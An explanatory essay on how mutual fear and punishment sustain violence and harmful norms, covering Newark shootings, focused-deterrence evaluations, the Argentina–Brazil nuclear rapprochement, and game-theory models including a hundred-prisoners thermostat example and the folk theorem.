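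The records show fairly clearly that shootings in Newark became deadlier, not more frequent. They cannot show whether shooters feared their victims or had just become less afraid of arrest, which might also have led them to shoot more carefully. O'Flaherty and Sethi concede that they have no direct evidence that anyone killed in self-protection. They also designed their model to explain the rise in lethality, so its fit with that rise is weak support. The theory is plausible, but establishing it would require evidence of what the shooters expected.

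### A warning that everyone hears

If fear is driving the killing, warning one person at a time will do little. In the violent equilibrium of the example above, people give up the heavier weapon only if killing would leave them worse off by more than 5, about five times the average. In the calm equilibrium, only people who would gain from killing want the heavier weapon. A penalty too small to make someone disarm when surrounded by enemies may therefore be enough once those enemies are disarming too.

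O'Flaherty and Sethi conclude that the message has to be public, so that people learn their rivals' incentives have changed as well as their own. They advise against billboards reading "Stop the killing", because people who see them learn that a lot of killing is going on. They also suggest that closing the most violent bars could backfire, because the customers would move to other bars and frighten the more peaceful drinkers there into arming themselves.

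Boston had already tried something close to a public warning in the mid-1990s. Officials and researchers there found that most youth homicides came from ongoing disputes among a small number of gang members whom the police knew well. Under Operation Ceasefire, they told gangs face to face that if a member shot someone, the authorities would go after the whole group by every legal means, from old warrants to probation rules. Outreach workers offered help to anyone who wanted to leave gang life. Other cities have copied the approach under the names *focused deterrence* and *group violence intervention*.

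The police warning is itself a threat, and carrying it out takes a lot of resources, but it can replace the threats that the gangs make against each other. A gang that expects the police to crack down on whichever group shoots next has less reason to fear its rivals, and so less reason to shoot first. This works only if the gang believes that its rivals have heard the warning and taken it seriously. Gathering the groups, or telling each what the others have been told, gives it some grounds for believing so.

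### How well it works

Police Chief Magazine's *Empowering Safer Choices for Stronger Communities* credits Ceasefire with cutting youth homicides in Boston by 63 percent. But violence was falling in many American cities at the time. O'Flaherty and Sethi describe a comparison of 95 large cities in which Boston's fall in gun killings of people aged 15 to 24 did not differ significantly from the average. Boston had so few such killings, 21 in 1996 and 10 in 1999, that even a real effect would have been hard to detect.

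Fair comparisons are generally hard to find. None of the 24 evaluations reviewed in *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021) was randomized, and in Braga, Weisburd and Turchan's *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* the more rigorous designs yielded smaller effects. A city that adopts a programme after a terrible year might have improved anyway. Using a comparison group from the same city can bias the result in the other direction. Braga, Zimmerman and colleagues explain in *Street Gangs, Gun Violence, and Focused Deterrence* (2019) that the strategy also aims to change gangs it doesn't target directly. If those gangs calm down too, comparing them with the targeted ones will make the programme look weaker than it is.

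The evidence has since improved. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) covers 50 controlled evaluations and finds an average crime reduction of 23 percent, or 16 percent in the nine that were randomized trials. Programmes aimed at gangs and violent groups had the largest effects.

Most of the randomized trials, however, treated individuals and not their groups. Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* that such a trial measures the effect of changing one person while everyone else stays the same. It will miss any retaliation that was avoided because the first shooting was prevented. They mention one trial, in the English West Midlands, that randomized whole organized crime groups. Members of the treated groups were 35 percent less likely to be arrested.

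Their own study covers Baltimore's Western police district, where 18 criminal groups had between 615 and 735 members, about 2 percent of the residents. From January 2022, police, outreach workers and local residents warned people at high risk of shooting someone or getting shot, and offered them services. Police meanwhile built cases against suspected shooters. Over 18 months, the combined number of homicide victims and people wounded by gunfire fell by 30 percent compared with similar parts of the city. There was no sign that the violence had moved elsewhere. Total arrests did not rise, but arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81 percent.

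That increase only raised the ratio of arrests to reported violent crimes from about 8 percent to 10 percent. Someone relying on their own experience would take a long time to notice such a change. Kapustin and colleagues think telling people directly may have made them revise their expectations much sooner.

By their estimate, the programme prevented about 71 homicides and shootings. By rough calculation, about 7 of these were prevented by keeping arrested people off the streets and 4 or 5 by services, counting only harm to the participants themselves. In Cincinnati, Engel, Tillyer and Corsaro (2013) likewise found that social services did not explain a decline in violence that was still present after 42 months. Deterrence could therefore explain much of the reduction in Baltimore, but the direct evidence for it comes from interviews and focus groups with 24 people who were already using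 the services. In the passages quoted, they mention fear of arrest but not feeling safer from rival groups.

Baltimore is also a poor test of the idea that everyone must hear the warning together. Nearly all the warnings went to individuals, and the only group meeting in those 18 months had eight participants, all from one group. The results also don't show the fall in lethality that one would expect from O'Flaherty and Sethi's model. Homicides fell by an estimated 27 percent and non-fatal shootings by 32 percent, so people who were shot seem to have been about as likely to die as before, although the homicide estimate is imprecise.

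Baltimore's citywide homicide rate from 2022 to 2025 was about 25 percent lower than a weighted average of other cities would predict. Another standard method gave a much smaller and statistically insignificant difference, so the result for the Western district is more convincing. Several of the researchers have worked on the programme for the city, some for pay, though the two lead authors have no such ties. Baltimore had tried the approach twice before, in the late 1990s and in 2014–15. Violence fell at first both times, but political conflict and poor management then contributed to the programmes' collapse.

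A large English trial should add to this evidence. According to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence*, researchers randomly assigned 2,976 people across five cities. Delivery ended in March 2026, and the final report is due in late 2027. This trial also randomizes individuals, so it may understate the benefit if the untreated friends and rivals of treated people also become less violent.

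### Newark since the study

O'Flaherty and Sethi expected Newark's murders to fall as abruptly as they had risen, and thought the fall might have begun in early 2008, when the city went more than forty days without a murder. Cruces suggested that a gang truce could explain the lull. The lull did not last, and the magazine article *Newark State of Mind* reports 93 murders for 2011.

The city had 31 killings in 2025, its lowest number since 1953 (Trapani, 2025, *Newark sees reduction in crime in 2025; lowest homicide rate since 1953*). Mayor Ras Baraka credited better policing and thanked the city's violence prevention office and community groups. But killings also fell sharply in Baltimore and Chicago, while Philadelphia had its lowest total in nearly 60 years and Camden its lowest since 1985 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Newark's own policies can't fully explain a decline that so many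 cities shared. If fear drove the earlier rise, a smaller share of the people shot in Newark should be dying now than in 2007. Police and hospital records could show whether this is true.

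## How Argentina and Brazil ended a nuclear rivalry

Government records and the memories of retired officials show what Argentina and Brazil thought while each was learning to make material that could be used in a bomb, whereas nobody wrote down what the shooters in Newark expected of one another. In the late 1970s both countries were military dictatorships with plans for war against each other. By the early 1990s each was letting the other inspect its nuclear plants.

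Argentina and Brazil were both developing *uranium enrichment*, which increases the proportion of uranium atoms that split easily. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations and highly enriched uranium can make bombs, so a neighbour who knows only that a plant exists cannot tell what it is for. Countries usually settle such doubts with *safeguards*, which are bookkeeping and inspections under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but Argentina and Brazil kept their most sensitive plants outside them.

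### From a dam to an inspection agency

Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel was over the Paraná River, where Brazil and Paraguay were planning a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, just upstream of Argentina. The dispute lasted from 1967 to 1979 and held up nuclear talks. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, count four failed attempts to draft a nuclear agreement in those years, three by Brazil and one by Argentina. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, said that such talks could advance only after the two countries had settled the dam dispute.

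Despite their rivalry, Argentina and Brazil both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they thought protected the great powers' privileges. In 1978 the United States passed a law blocking nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their facilities. Argentina and Brazil then stepped up their own work on enrichment, partly in secret. Argentina authorised a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and Brazil began a "parallel" programme in which the army, navy and air force each had its own laboratories.

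In October 1979 Argentina accepted Brazil's plans for the dam, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty governing that stretch of river. Seven months later General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935, and the two countries, both still dictatorships, signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement.

Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982 and elected a civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, the next year. Brazil also got a civilian president, José Sarney, in 1985. The table lists the main overtures of this period.

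| Date | Overture | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil privately that it can enrich uranium before announcing it | Figueiredo sends congratulations, and Brazil gives Argentina similar notice in September 1987 |
| May 1984 | A Brazilian diplomat unofficially suggests that both countries renounce nuclear explosions | Argentina agrees, but Brazil's foreign ministry finds no support at home and drops the idea |
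| March 1985 | Argentina proposes mutual inspections | Brazil declines, but in November accepts a joint working group |
| July 1987 | Alfonsín shows Sarney the plant at Pilcaniyeu | Sarney shows Alfonsín Brazil's enrichment plant at Aramar in April 1988 |

In November 1990 the next two presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed on a common system to account for nuclear material. A participant recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the negotiators had first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, without a new organisation. But the agreement of 18 July 1991 led to one, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021) describe the agreement from inside the agency. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and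 Brazil in 1998.

### How frightened were they?

Neither Argentina nor Brazil threatened the other with nuclear weapons, so their rivalry was at most the early stage of a coercive equilibrium, when each side keeps the means to build a weapon in case the other builds one. Historians disagree about whether it reached that stage.

On one reading, each country wanted enrichment as insurance against the other's ambitions, and the two presidents had to dispel a real fear. There is evidence for this. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Brazil's foreign minister told Geisel that Argentina had the will and the ability to do the same. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, who advised that minister, recalled that Brazil's officers trained for a war with Argentina as the one they were most likely to fight. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) quotes a September 1982 intelligence estimate in which American analysts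 warned that if either country built a nuclear device, the other might rush to get nuclear weapons. In October 1985, a month before Alfonsín and Sarney first met, Argentina reported that Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

The other reading is that neither side ever much feared that the other would build a bomb. Former officials from both countries met in Rio de Janeiro in 2012 to discuss newly declassified documents with historians. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes from this and other research that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Spektor (2015) largely agrees in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*. Some senior Brazilians thought that Argentina might one day build a nuclear explosive, but he finds no sign that they felt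 any urgency about it.

Two episodes tested this. Argentina's announcement of its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1983 surprised Brazilian officials, and Brazil's nuclear establishment worked harder to catch up. But a Brazilian diplomat in Buenos Aires checked the plant's electricity supply and found too little power to run the compressors on a significant scale. Then, in August 1986, a newspaper revealed that Brazil's air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, apparently for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina that they were for storing nuclear waste. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs at Argentina's nuclear commission, recalled "some bewilderment" but no major concern. Argentine officials already knew about Brazil's secret enrichment work and rather sympathised with it, since they were doing the same for similar reasons.

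These accounts are mostly the memories of diplomats proud of the outcome. Mallea and colleagues admit that the witnesses tended to make cooperation sound smoother than the documents show it was. At an earlier meeting, in 1996, nobody challenged the claim that the Cachimbo shafts seriously worried Argentina. The Argentines may also have been too relaxed. In 1990 Brazil's science minister revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a 50-page document with plans for a nuclear weapons programme.

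If fear was weak, something else must explain the inspections. One possible explanation is money, because both countries had heavy debts and high inflation, and their finance ministries thought the nuclear programmes were putting off foreign investors. Another is American pressure. In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, suggested to both governments that they inspect each other. Argentina was interested but Brazil was not. Over the next decade, officials in both countries came to see mutual inspections as a way to keep their programmes without submitting to the treaty. The return of civilian rule also helped, since both presidents wanted to bring their armed forces under control, but it can't have started the process, because the dictators signed the agreements of 1979 and 1980. According to *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for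 Prestige, 1972–1980* (Dunlap, 2021), nuclear officials were already moving towards technical cooperation while their governments were still quarrelling.

The second reading seems closer to the evidence, at least for the 1980s. That makes the case a less impressive example of reassurance than people often assume, since a neighbour who isn't very frightened is easier to calm. It does show how governments can keep an awkward discovery from causing alarm, and three theories help explain how.

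### Concessions that an aggressor would not make

Aggressors also want to seem peaceful, so friendly words prove little. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that states can reassure each other through concessions that require real sacrifice. This works if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

Suppose that a state loses 4 if it makes a concession and the other side takes advantage of it. If the other side responds in kind, a peaceful state gains 6 from the cooperation that follows, while a state planning to attack later gains only 2 from having lulled its victim. If both responses are equally likely, the peaceful state gains 1 on average from conceding and the aggressor loses 1. Only the peaceful state would concede, so a concession shows the other side that the state is peaceful. If the possible loss were only 1, the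 aggressor would concede too, and the other side would learn nothing. If it were 8, even the peaceful state would not concede.

A state can also use a concession to learn what kind of rival it faces. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, describes a game of Kydd's in which two sides meet twice and can use the first meeting to learn about each other. In an invented example, mutual peace is worth 1 to each side, mutual hostility 0, attacking a peaceful neighbour 0.5, and being attacked while peaceful −1. If the two meet only once, a peaceful state can risk peace if it thinks the chance that its neighbour is an aggressor is at most one third. If they meet twice and aggressors never pretend to be peaceful, it can risk a peaceful first move even when that chance is as high as 60 percent, because a peaceful response makes peace possible in the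 second round, while a hostile first move rules that out. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory tests that strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicted.

By Kydd's standard, the presidential visits were weak signals. Alfonsín's tour of the Itaipu dam in November 1985 was a generous gesture, since Argentina had opposed the project for years, but it gave up nothing of military value. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu as a visitor rather than an inspector, and Argentina had announced the plant four years earlier. An Argentine government that wanted a bomb could have offered him the same tour. But opening a plant did have a drawback for people who valued secrecy. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney not to return the invitation because he expected demands for more openness to follow. The inspections of 1991 were a much better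 signal, since a country that was secretly making bomb material would have risked getting caught. They came eleven years after the first nuclear agreement, so the two countries had built much of their trust before they had the strongest evidence for it.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the theory to Kydd's most famous example, the steps Mikhail Gorbachev took to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

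In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual method, which he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps, invites the other to respond, and takes the steps on schedule even if the first ones get no response. Throughout, it keeps enough force to defend itself. If the other side responds, the next steps can be larger.

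The two theories differ on how large the early steps should be. Osgood wants them small enough that nobody can do much damage by exploiting them, but an aggressor could then take them too without giving up much. A series of small steps may still be informative, because an aggressor gives up more the longer it pretends.

Argentina and Brazil came fairly close to Osgood's method without adopting it as a plan. Neither announced a schedule, but they reciprocated each other's gestures and moved from private notices to visits and then to inspections. Argentina also persisted when Brazil refused. If it had always matched Brazil's last move, the process would have ended in 1985. Argentine officials knew that Sarney had less freedom than Alfonsín, because Sarney had not won an election and Brazil's armed forces, unlike Argentina's, had not just lost a war. Spektor calls their policy "strategic patience".

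One of the gestures Brazil returned was an advance in its nuclear capability rather than a concession. In 1987 it announced that it too could enrich uranium. In a spiral of fear this should have made matters worse, but Rubens Ricupero, the envoy who brought Alfonsín the news, thought it made agreement easier. Brazil's nuclear establishment had been unwilling to freeze the competition while it was behind, and now it had caught up. This rivalry seems to have been more about prestige than fear.

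### When a peaceful act looks hostile

The shafts at Cachimbo and the plant at Pilcaniyeu could have looked like preparations for a bomb, whatever their real purpose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study repeated dealings between two sides that sometimes misread each other in this way.

In the model, each side is either normal, meaning it wants peace if it can have it, or bad, meaning it is always hostile. The sides take turns moving first. The side that moves second always recognizes a hostile act but occasionally mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. The consequences of that mistake depend on who knows about it.

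If both sides know what each of them saw, two normal sides eventually reach lasting peace. A side that meets hostility can tell that it comes from a misreading, so it keeps making peaceful moves until the other side sees one correctly. If each side knows only what it saw itself, a single misreading at the start can trap two normal sides in permanent conflict. The first side acts peacefully, but the second sees an attack and hits back. The first doesn't know why, so each side now has what looks like good evidence that the other is bad.

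The two sides can escape the trap if memories are short. Suppose each generation of leaders sees only the other side's latest act but knows how long the two sides have been dealing with each other. Suppose also that each side initially sees a 10 percent chance that the other is bad, and that 5 percent of peaceful acts look hostile. A leader who sees a hostile act in the first period raises that estimate to 69 percent. With the payoffs used above, a peaceful first move is worthwhile only if the estimate is below about 47 percent, so the leader is hostile in turn, and the hostility passes back and forth. As time passes, there have been more occasions on which an accident could have started the hostility, so a hostile act is weaker evidence of a bad opponent. The estimate is 53 percent after two periods and 44 percent after three, when a normal leader tries peace again, whatever the other side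 did last.

The conflict therefore ends even though neither side has changed its aims or learned what went wrong, and it will start again the next time one side misreads the other.

If only 1 percent of peaceful acts look hostile, each apparent attack is more convincing, and the sides wait twelve periods before a fresh start instead of three. As a result, making mistakes rarer barely reduces the share of periods that open with hostility, which is about 5 percent in both cases.

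Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to Colombia's, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeatedly between 1851 and 1902 and then coexisted more peacefully for four decades. A far worse war broke out in 1948 and led to a power-sharing agreement in 1957, which hard-liners arranged although neither side had softened. The comparison is loose because sharing power also changes what each side stands to lose, so time alone didn't bring about the peace of 1957.

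Argentina and Brazil had no such cycle in their nuclear relations. Under the model, one possible reason is that they notified each other before each announcement, and Brazil sent an explanation after the news about Cachimbo. This made it less likely that one side would draw a conclusion without the other knowing, which brought them closer to the version of the model in which both sides can see the mistakes. It depended on Argentina believing the explanation, or at least not disputing it.

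### Wars that reassurance would not prevent

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that wars often have causes other than the mistaken or pessimistic expectations central to all three theories. War is destructive, so there should nearly always be some division of the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting. His main explanations for why states fail to find it were private information and promises that nobody can rely on.

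Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. The challenger knows its own strength, but the defender knows only that the challenger would win either 40 percent of the time or 80 percent. A weak challenger would expect 30 from war and a strong one 70. If the defender offers 70, it keeps 30 and avoids war. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when the challenger is weak but has to fight when the challenger is strong, and then it expects only 10. The lower offer is better on average if the chance of facing a weak challenger is more than one third. A strong challenger can't prevent the low offer by saying that it is strong, since a weak one would say the same. Neither side fears a surprise attack, and knowing that the other prefers peace would not remove the risk of war.

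Shifts in power cause a different problem. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for eleven years, and a single war, in which each side would again lose 10, settles who owns it. A declining state has a 40 percent chance of winning this year but only a 10 percent chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth 430 to it. If it waits, its rival can give it at most 100 this year. After that the rival could get 890 by force, so it has no reason to leave the declining state more than 110 over the remaining ten years, which makes waiting worth at most 210. The rival would gladly promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong, and the declining state may attack because it correctly predicts this.

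One can tell these conflicts apart by asking what would make each side stop.

| | Fear of attack | Hidden strength | Shifting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a side still fight if it knew the other would not attack? | No | Yes, if the offer is too low | Yes, to avoid a worse deal later |
| Who is likely to start the war? | The more alarmed side | A side stronger than its rival believes | The declining side |
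| What would help? | Proof of peaceful aims | Proof of strength | A way to bind the rising side |

Timing is also useful evidence. If fear is the cause, hostility should fall soon after credible inspections begin, even if neither side's strength has changed. If hidden strength is the cause, a few battles may lead to a settlement by showing who is winning. Private records of leaders' discussions are better evidence, because almost every government publicly claims to be acting in self-defence. Wars can have more than one of these causes.

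The Itaipu dispute was clearly about how to divide the use of a river, and it ended in a bargain, with relations mostly improving afterwards. The nuclear case is harder to classify. Argentina was losing ground to Brazil by the 1980s, which on Fearon's account should have made it the more dangerous of the two, but it pressed for inspections instead. Spektor attributes to the political scientist Charles Kupchan, among others, the view that a weakened Argentina wanted to constrain a neighbour that might otherwise have gone ahead without any commitments. If so, ABACC both reassured Argentina about what Brazil was doing in 1991 and made it harder for a stronger Brazil to change course later.

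That concern returned when Brazil revived its nuclear plans in the 2000s. According to an American diplomatic cable from 2009, Argentine officials had considered what to do in the unlikely event that Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to build a bomb. They said they would respond by building something advanced but peaceful, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, to show what Argentina could do.

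## A hundred prisoners and a thermostat

The armed neighbours in the Hobbesian trap attack because neither can be sure what the other wants. In 2023 Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has worked on AI safety theory, published a thought experiment in which people make each other miserable even though they all want the same thing and know that the others want it too.

A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. Every ten seconds, the temperature of the whole prison in degrees Celsius becomes the average of their settings. The heat hurts but never kills, because the prisoners' bodies repair themselves. Each prisoner wants only to be cooler, and every extra degree is equally bad. If they all chose 30, they would be pleasantly warm. Instead they follow a rule that normally requires everyone to choose 99. If anyone picks a number lower than the rule requires, everyone must choose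 100 in the next round. After a round in which everyone obeys, the required number goes back to 99.

| Settings | Temperature |
|---|---|
| All at 99 | 99.00 |
| One at 30, the rest at 99 | 98.31 |
| All at 100 | 100.00 |
| One at 30, the rest at 100 | 99.30 |
| Two at 30, the rest at 100 | 98.60 |
| All at 30 | 30.00 |

A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 for one round cools the prison by 0.69 degrees, then suffers an extra degree in the next round. One who leaves it at 30 permanently gets 98.31 degrees in the first round and 99.3 from then on, because the other 99 prisoners choose 100 every time. The others can't punish a lone dissenter more harshly, but 99.3 is still hotter than the 99 degrees everyone gets by obeying. So nobody gains by disobeying alone, which makes the arrangement a mutually coercive equilibrium.

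### What patience makes possible

Game theorists call the general result behind this example the *folk theorem* because they knew it in the 1950s, long before anyone published it. It applies to games that the same players repeat with no known last round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the standard version.

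A list of payoffs is *feasible* if the players could produce it by some pattern of choices, including taking turns. The prisoners can produce any temperature from 30 to 100. Each player *i* also has a *minmax* payoff, *m*ᵢ, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can:

*m*ᵢ = min (over the others' choices) of max (over *i*'s own choices) of *i*'s payoff.

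If we count a temperature of 99 as a payoff of −99, a prisoner's minmax payoff is −99.3. Patience is a number δ between 0 and 1, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. A player who receives *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ and so on has an average payoff of

(1 − δ)(*g*₁ + δ*g*₂ + δ²*g*₃ + …).

Now take any feasible payoffs *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ in which every player gets more than its minmax payoff, so that *v*ᵢ > *m*ᵢ for each *i*. According to the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets *v*ᵢ on average.

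In the proof, the players follow whatever pattern yields those payoffs, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. A patient player won't accept an endless loss for one round's gain. To keep the prison at 99 degrees, δ must be at least about 0.7, which means a degree in the next round matters at least 70 percent as much as a degree now. Hotter equilibria require more patience, with a δ of about 0.87 at 99.2 degrees. If the prisoners are patient enough, any temperature from 30 up to just below 99.3 can be an equilibrium.

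The theorem covers good outcomes as well. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least one quarter.

Taylor wrote the example as a dialogue about whether to punish people who had reduced the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI. One character argues that giving players a costly way to hurt each other lowers everyone's minmax payoff, so worse outcomes become possible equilibria, while mutual cooperation was already possible. This is correct for very patient players, but a harsher penalty can sustain cooperation among impatient ones. If a defector could expect −5 in every later round instead of 1, cooperation would need a δ of only one tenth. So the theorem alone is not much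 of an argument against punishment.

A known last round would free the prisoners if nobody carried out threats that had stopped being useful. They would all choose 30 in the last round and, by the same backward reasoning as in the rocket experiment, in every earlier round. But a little doubt about the others' sanity can undo this reasoning. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in long two-player games, a tiny chance that the opponent is a "crazy" type who punishes regardless can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows. Which outcome depends on the kind of craziness the players suspect.

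### Punishing those who will not punish

Many readers of Taylor's example asked why anyone would punish a person for cooling the room. The concept of Nash equilibrium doesn't fully answer them, because it doesn't require a threat to be worth carrying out once someone has defied it. A stricter standard, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, requires every player's strategy to remain a best response after any history, even one that wouldn't occur if everyone followed their strategies.

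*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a later post by another writer, simplifies the example so that after one low setting everyone chooses 100 for ever. That version fails the stricter test because, once the others are going to choose 100 whatever happens, a prisoner who turns the dial down gets 0.7 degrees of relief and no added punishment. Taylor's own version passes, although one reader concluded that it must fail too. Its punishment lasts one round and starts again if anyone chooses less than 100. A prisoner who chooses 30 during the punishment lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees in that round, but then suffers another round at 100 instead of 99. If δ is at least 0.7, the prisoner gains nothing by doing this.

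The rule therefore has to cover people who fail to punish as well as the original offender. If it didn't, each prisoner would leave the punishing to the others and nobody would do it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the same problem in human cooperation. Punishing free riders helps everyone but burdens the punisher, so those who cooperate but never punish come out ahead. Punishing the non-punishers raises the same problem again, because people can leave that to others too.

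Earlier proofs of the folk theorem for credible threats relied on an endless ladder of this kind, with each level of punishment enforcing the one below. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can fail when punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim. Each level then has to be more severe than the last, and lengthening the punishments eventually stops helping because players care little about the distant future. Their solution for two players resembles that of Taylor's prisoners. It replaces the ladder with a single rule, under which both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and any lapse restarts the count.

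Larger groups can't always punish everyone at once, so they may need to reward the punishers afterwards. They can't reward only the punishers if everyone's payoffs rise and fall together. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose one of two options, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by disagreeing with each other, but they can't do this to all three at once. Whatever the players plan, at least one of them can get an average of one quarter by changing its choice, and no credible threat can hold the group below that. The prisoners' payoffs move together too, but their threat remains credible because everyone choosing 100 is the worst outcome for all of them at once.

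### How many rebels it takes

The threat that sustains 99 degrees deters only prisoners who act alone. Two prisoners who keep their dials at 30 get 98.6 degrees even if the other 98 punish them by setting theirs to 100. Two who rebel together for one round also gain, because the temperature is 1.38 degrees below 99 in that round and only 1 degree above it in the next.

If *k* prisoners keep rebelling under full punishment, the temperature is 100 − 0.7*k*. They end up cooler than at an equilibrium temperature *T* only if *k* is greater than (100 − *T*)/0.7. That takes three rebels when the equilibrium is 98 degrees and 58 when it is 60 degrees, so a milder equilibrium is harder to escape.

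*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* identifies another weakness in the rule. If one prisoner will choose 30 no matter what, the rule requires the others to choose 100 for ever, so it has no further punishment for anyone who joins the rebel. Each of them does better to join, and the prison cools to 30. If the prison starts at 99 degrees, the first rebel suffers only an extra 0.3 degrees while waiting for others to join. If it starts at 60, the first rebel raises the temperature to 99.3, and it stays above 60 until 57 others have joined. The others must also believe that the first rebel will never give in, because otherwise they may prefer to keep punishing and wait.

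A graded punishment removes this weakness. Suppose the required number starts at 79 and rises by one for each person who disobeyed in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. If one prisoner rebels permanently, the temperature rises to 79.5, and each of the next twenty rebels raises it a little more. Another prisoner gains by joining only after 21 people have rebelled.

In 1959 the mathematician Robert Aumann proposed a test of whether an equilibrium can survive this sort of teamwork. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. All hundred prisoners would gain by choosing 30 for ever, so every hotter arrangement fails the test. But Aumann allowed a group to commit to a plan for every future round, which real rebels can rarely do. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2019) let groups agree only on what to do in the current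 round. They find that even then, only the best outcome survives if everyone's interests are exactly the same.

The prison at 60 degrees shows why. If everyone switches to 30 for one round, the prison is 30 degrees cooler, but the rule then calls for a round at 100, which is 40 degrees hotter than usual. But when that round arrives, they can all choose 30 again and be 70 degrees cooler than the rule requires. They never have to carry out the punishment, so it can't deter them from rebelling.

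This supports the readers who thought that people with identical interests would find a way out. But a slight difference in interests can be enough to keep them stuck. In one of Ali and Liu's examples, two players agree about everything except one outcome, which is slightly bad for one of them and slightly good for the other. If they are patient, they can be stuck with payoffs close to 0 although both could have 1. This can happen when a scapegoat is chosen in advance for every possible group of rebels. If the group rebels, everyone punishes the scapegoat as if it had acted alone and pardons the rest. The scapegoat therefore refuses to take part, and the rebellion never starts.

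People who live under a harmful custom nearly always differ in some way, so a shared interest in ending it may not be enough. But Ali and Liu assume that rebels cannot change what everyone expects to happen afterwards, and changing those expectations is the main purpose of a public campaign.

### How anyone would get there

None of this explains why the prisoners would have settled on 99, when 30 or 31 would also be an equilibrium. One reader of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* tested this with a simulation. Each agent always chose 30, always chose 100, obeyed Taylor's rule or chose at random, and occasionally switched strategies, usually to one that had done better. In all ten runs, every agent was choosing 30 within 10,000 steps. The agents started with a random mixture of strategies, so this is some evidence that a disorganised group won't settle on 99. The simulation didn't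 test whether a group already at 99 would leave it.

Another reader suggested a more believable history. Perhaps the prison was once freezing, so high settings helped everyone and people had good reason to punish low ones. The climate then slowly warmed, but by that time anyone who questioned the rule would be treated as an offender. On this account, a harmful norm is most likely to be one that used to be useful, or that people still think is useful.

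### Paying to enforce a harmful norm

In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a result much like the folk theorem in a model of how customs evolve. If people who break a custom, or who fail to punish those who break it, lose more than they would by complying and punishing, the custom can last whether or not it does any good. According to their paper's title, punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment can preserve. On its account, competition between groups favours helpful norms over harmful ones. This competition need not involve war, since people may move to more successful groups or imitate them.

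In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would pay to uphold a norm that made their group poorer. In Melbourne, 232 students played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, every player received 30 units, worth AU$1.20, and could put up to 20 of them into a common pot. In the harmful version, each unit in the pot paid 0.2 units to each of the four members. The giver lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2. In the neutral version, each member received 0.25, so the group neither gained nor lost. In half the groups, after seeing what everyone had given, a player could also spend 1 unit to punish another member by taking away 3.

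| Average contribution per round, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Harmful version | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Of the players who could punish, 72 percent did so at least once, and most penalties went to players who gave less than the others. In the harmful version, the extra contributions cost each player 10.8 units over the whole game, or about 43 cents. The penalties probably cost more. Groups in that version handed out an average of 39 penalty points over the first 19 rounds, and each point destroyed 4 units in total, or about 39 units per player. A few very punitive groups raised this average, and the median group lost about 12 units per player.

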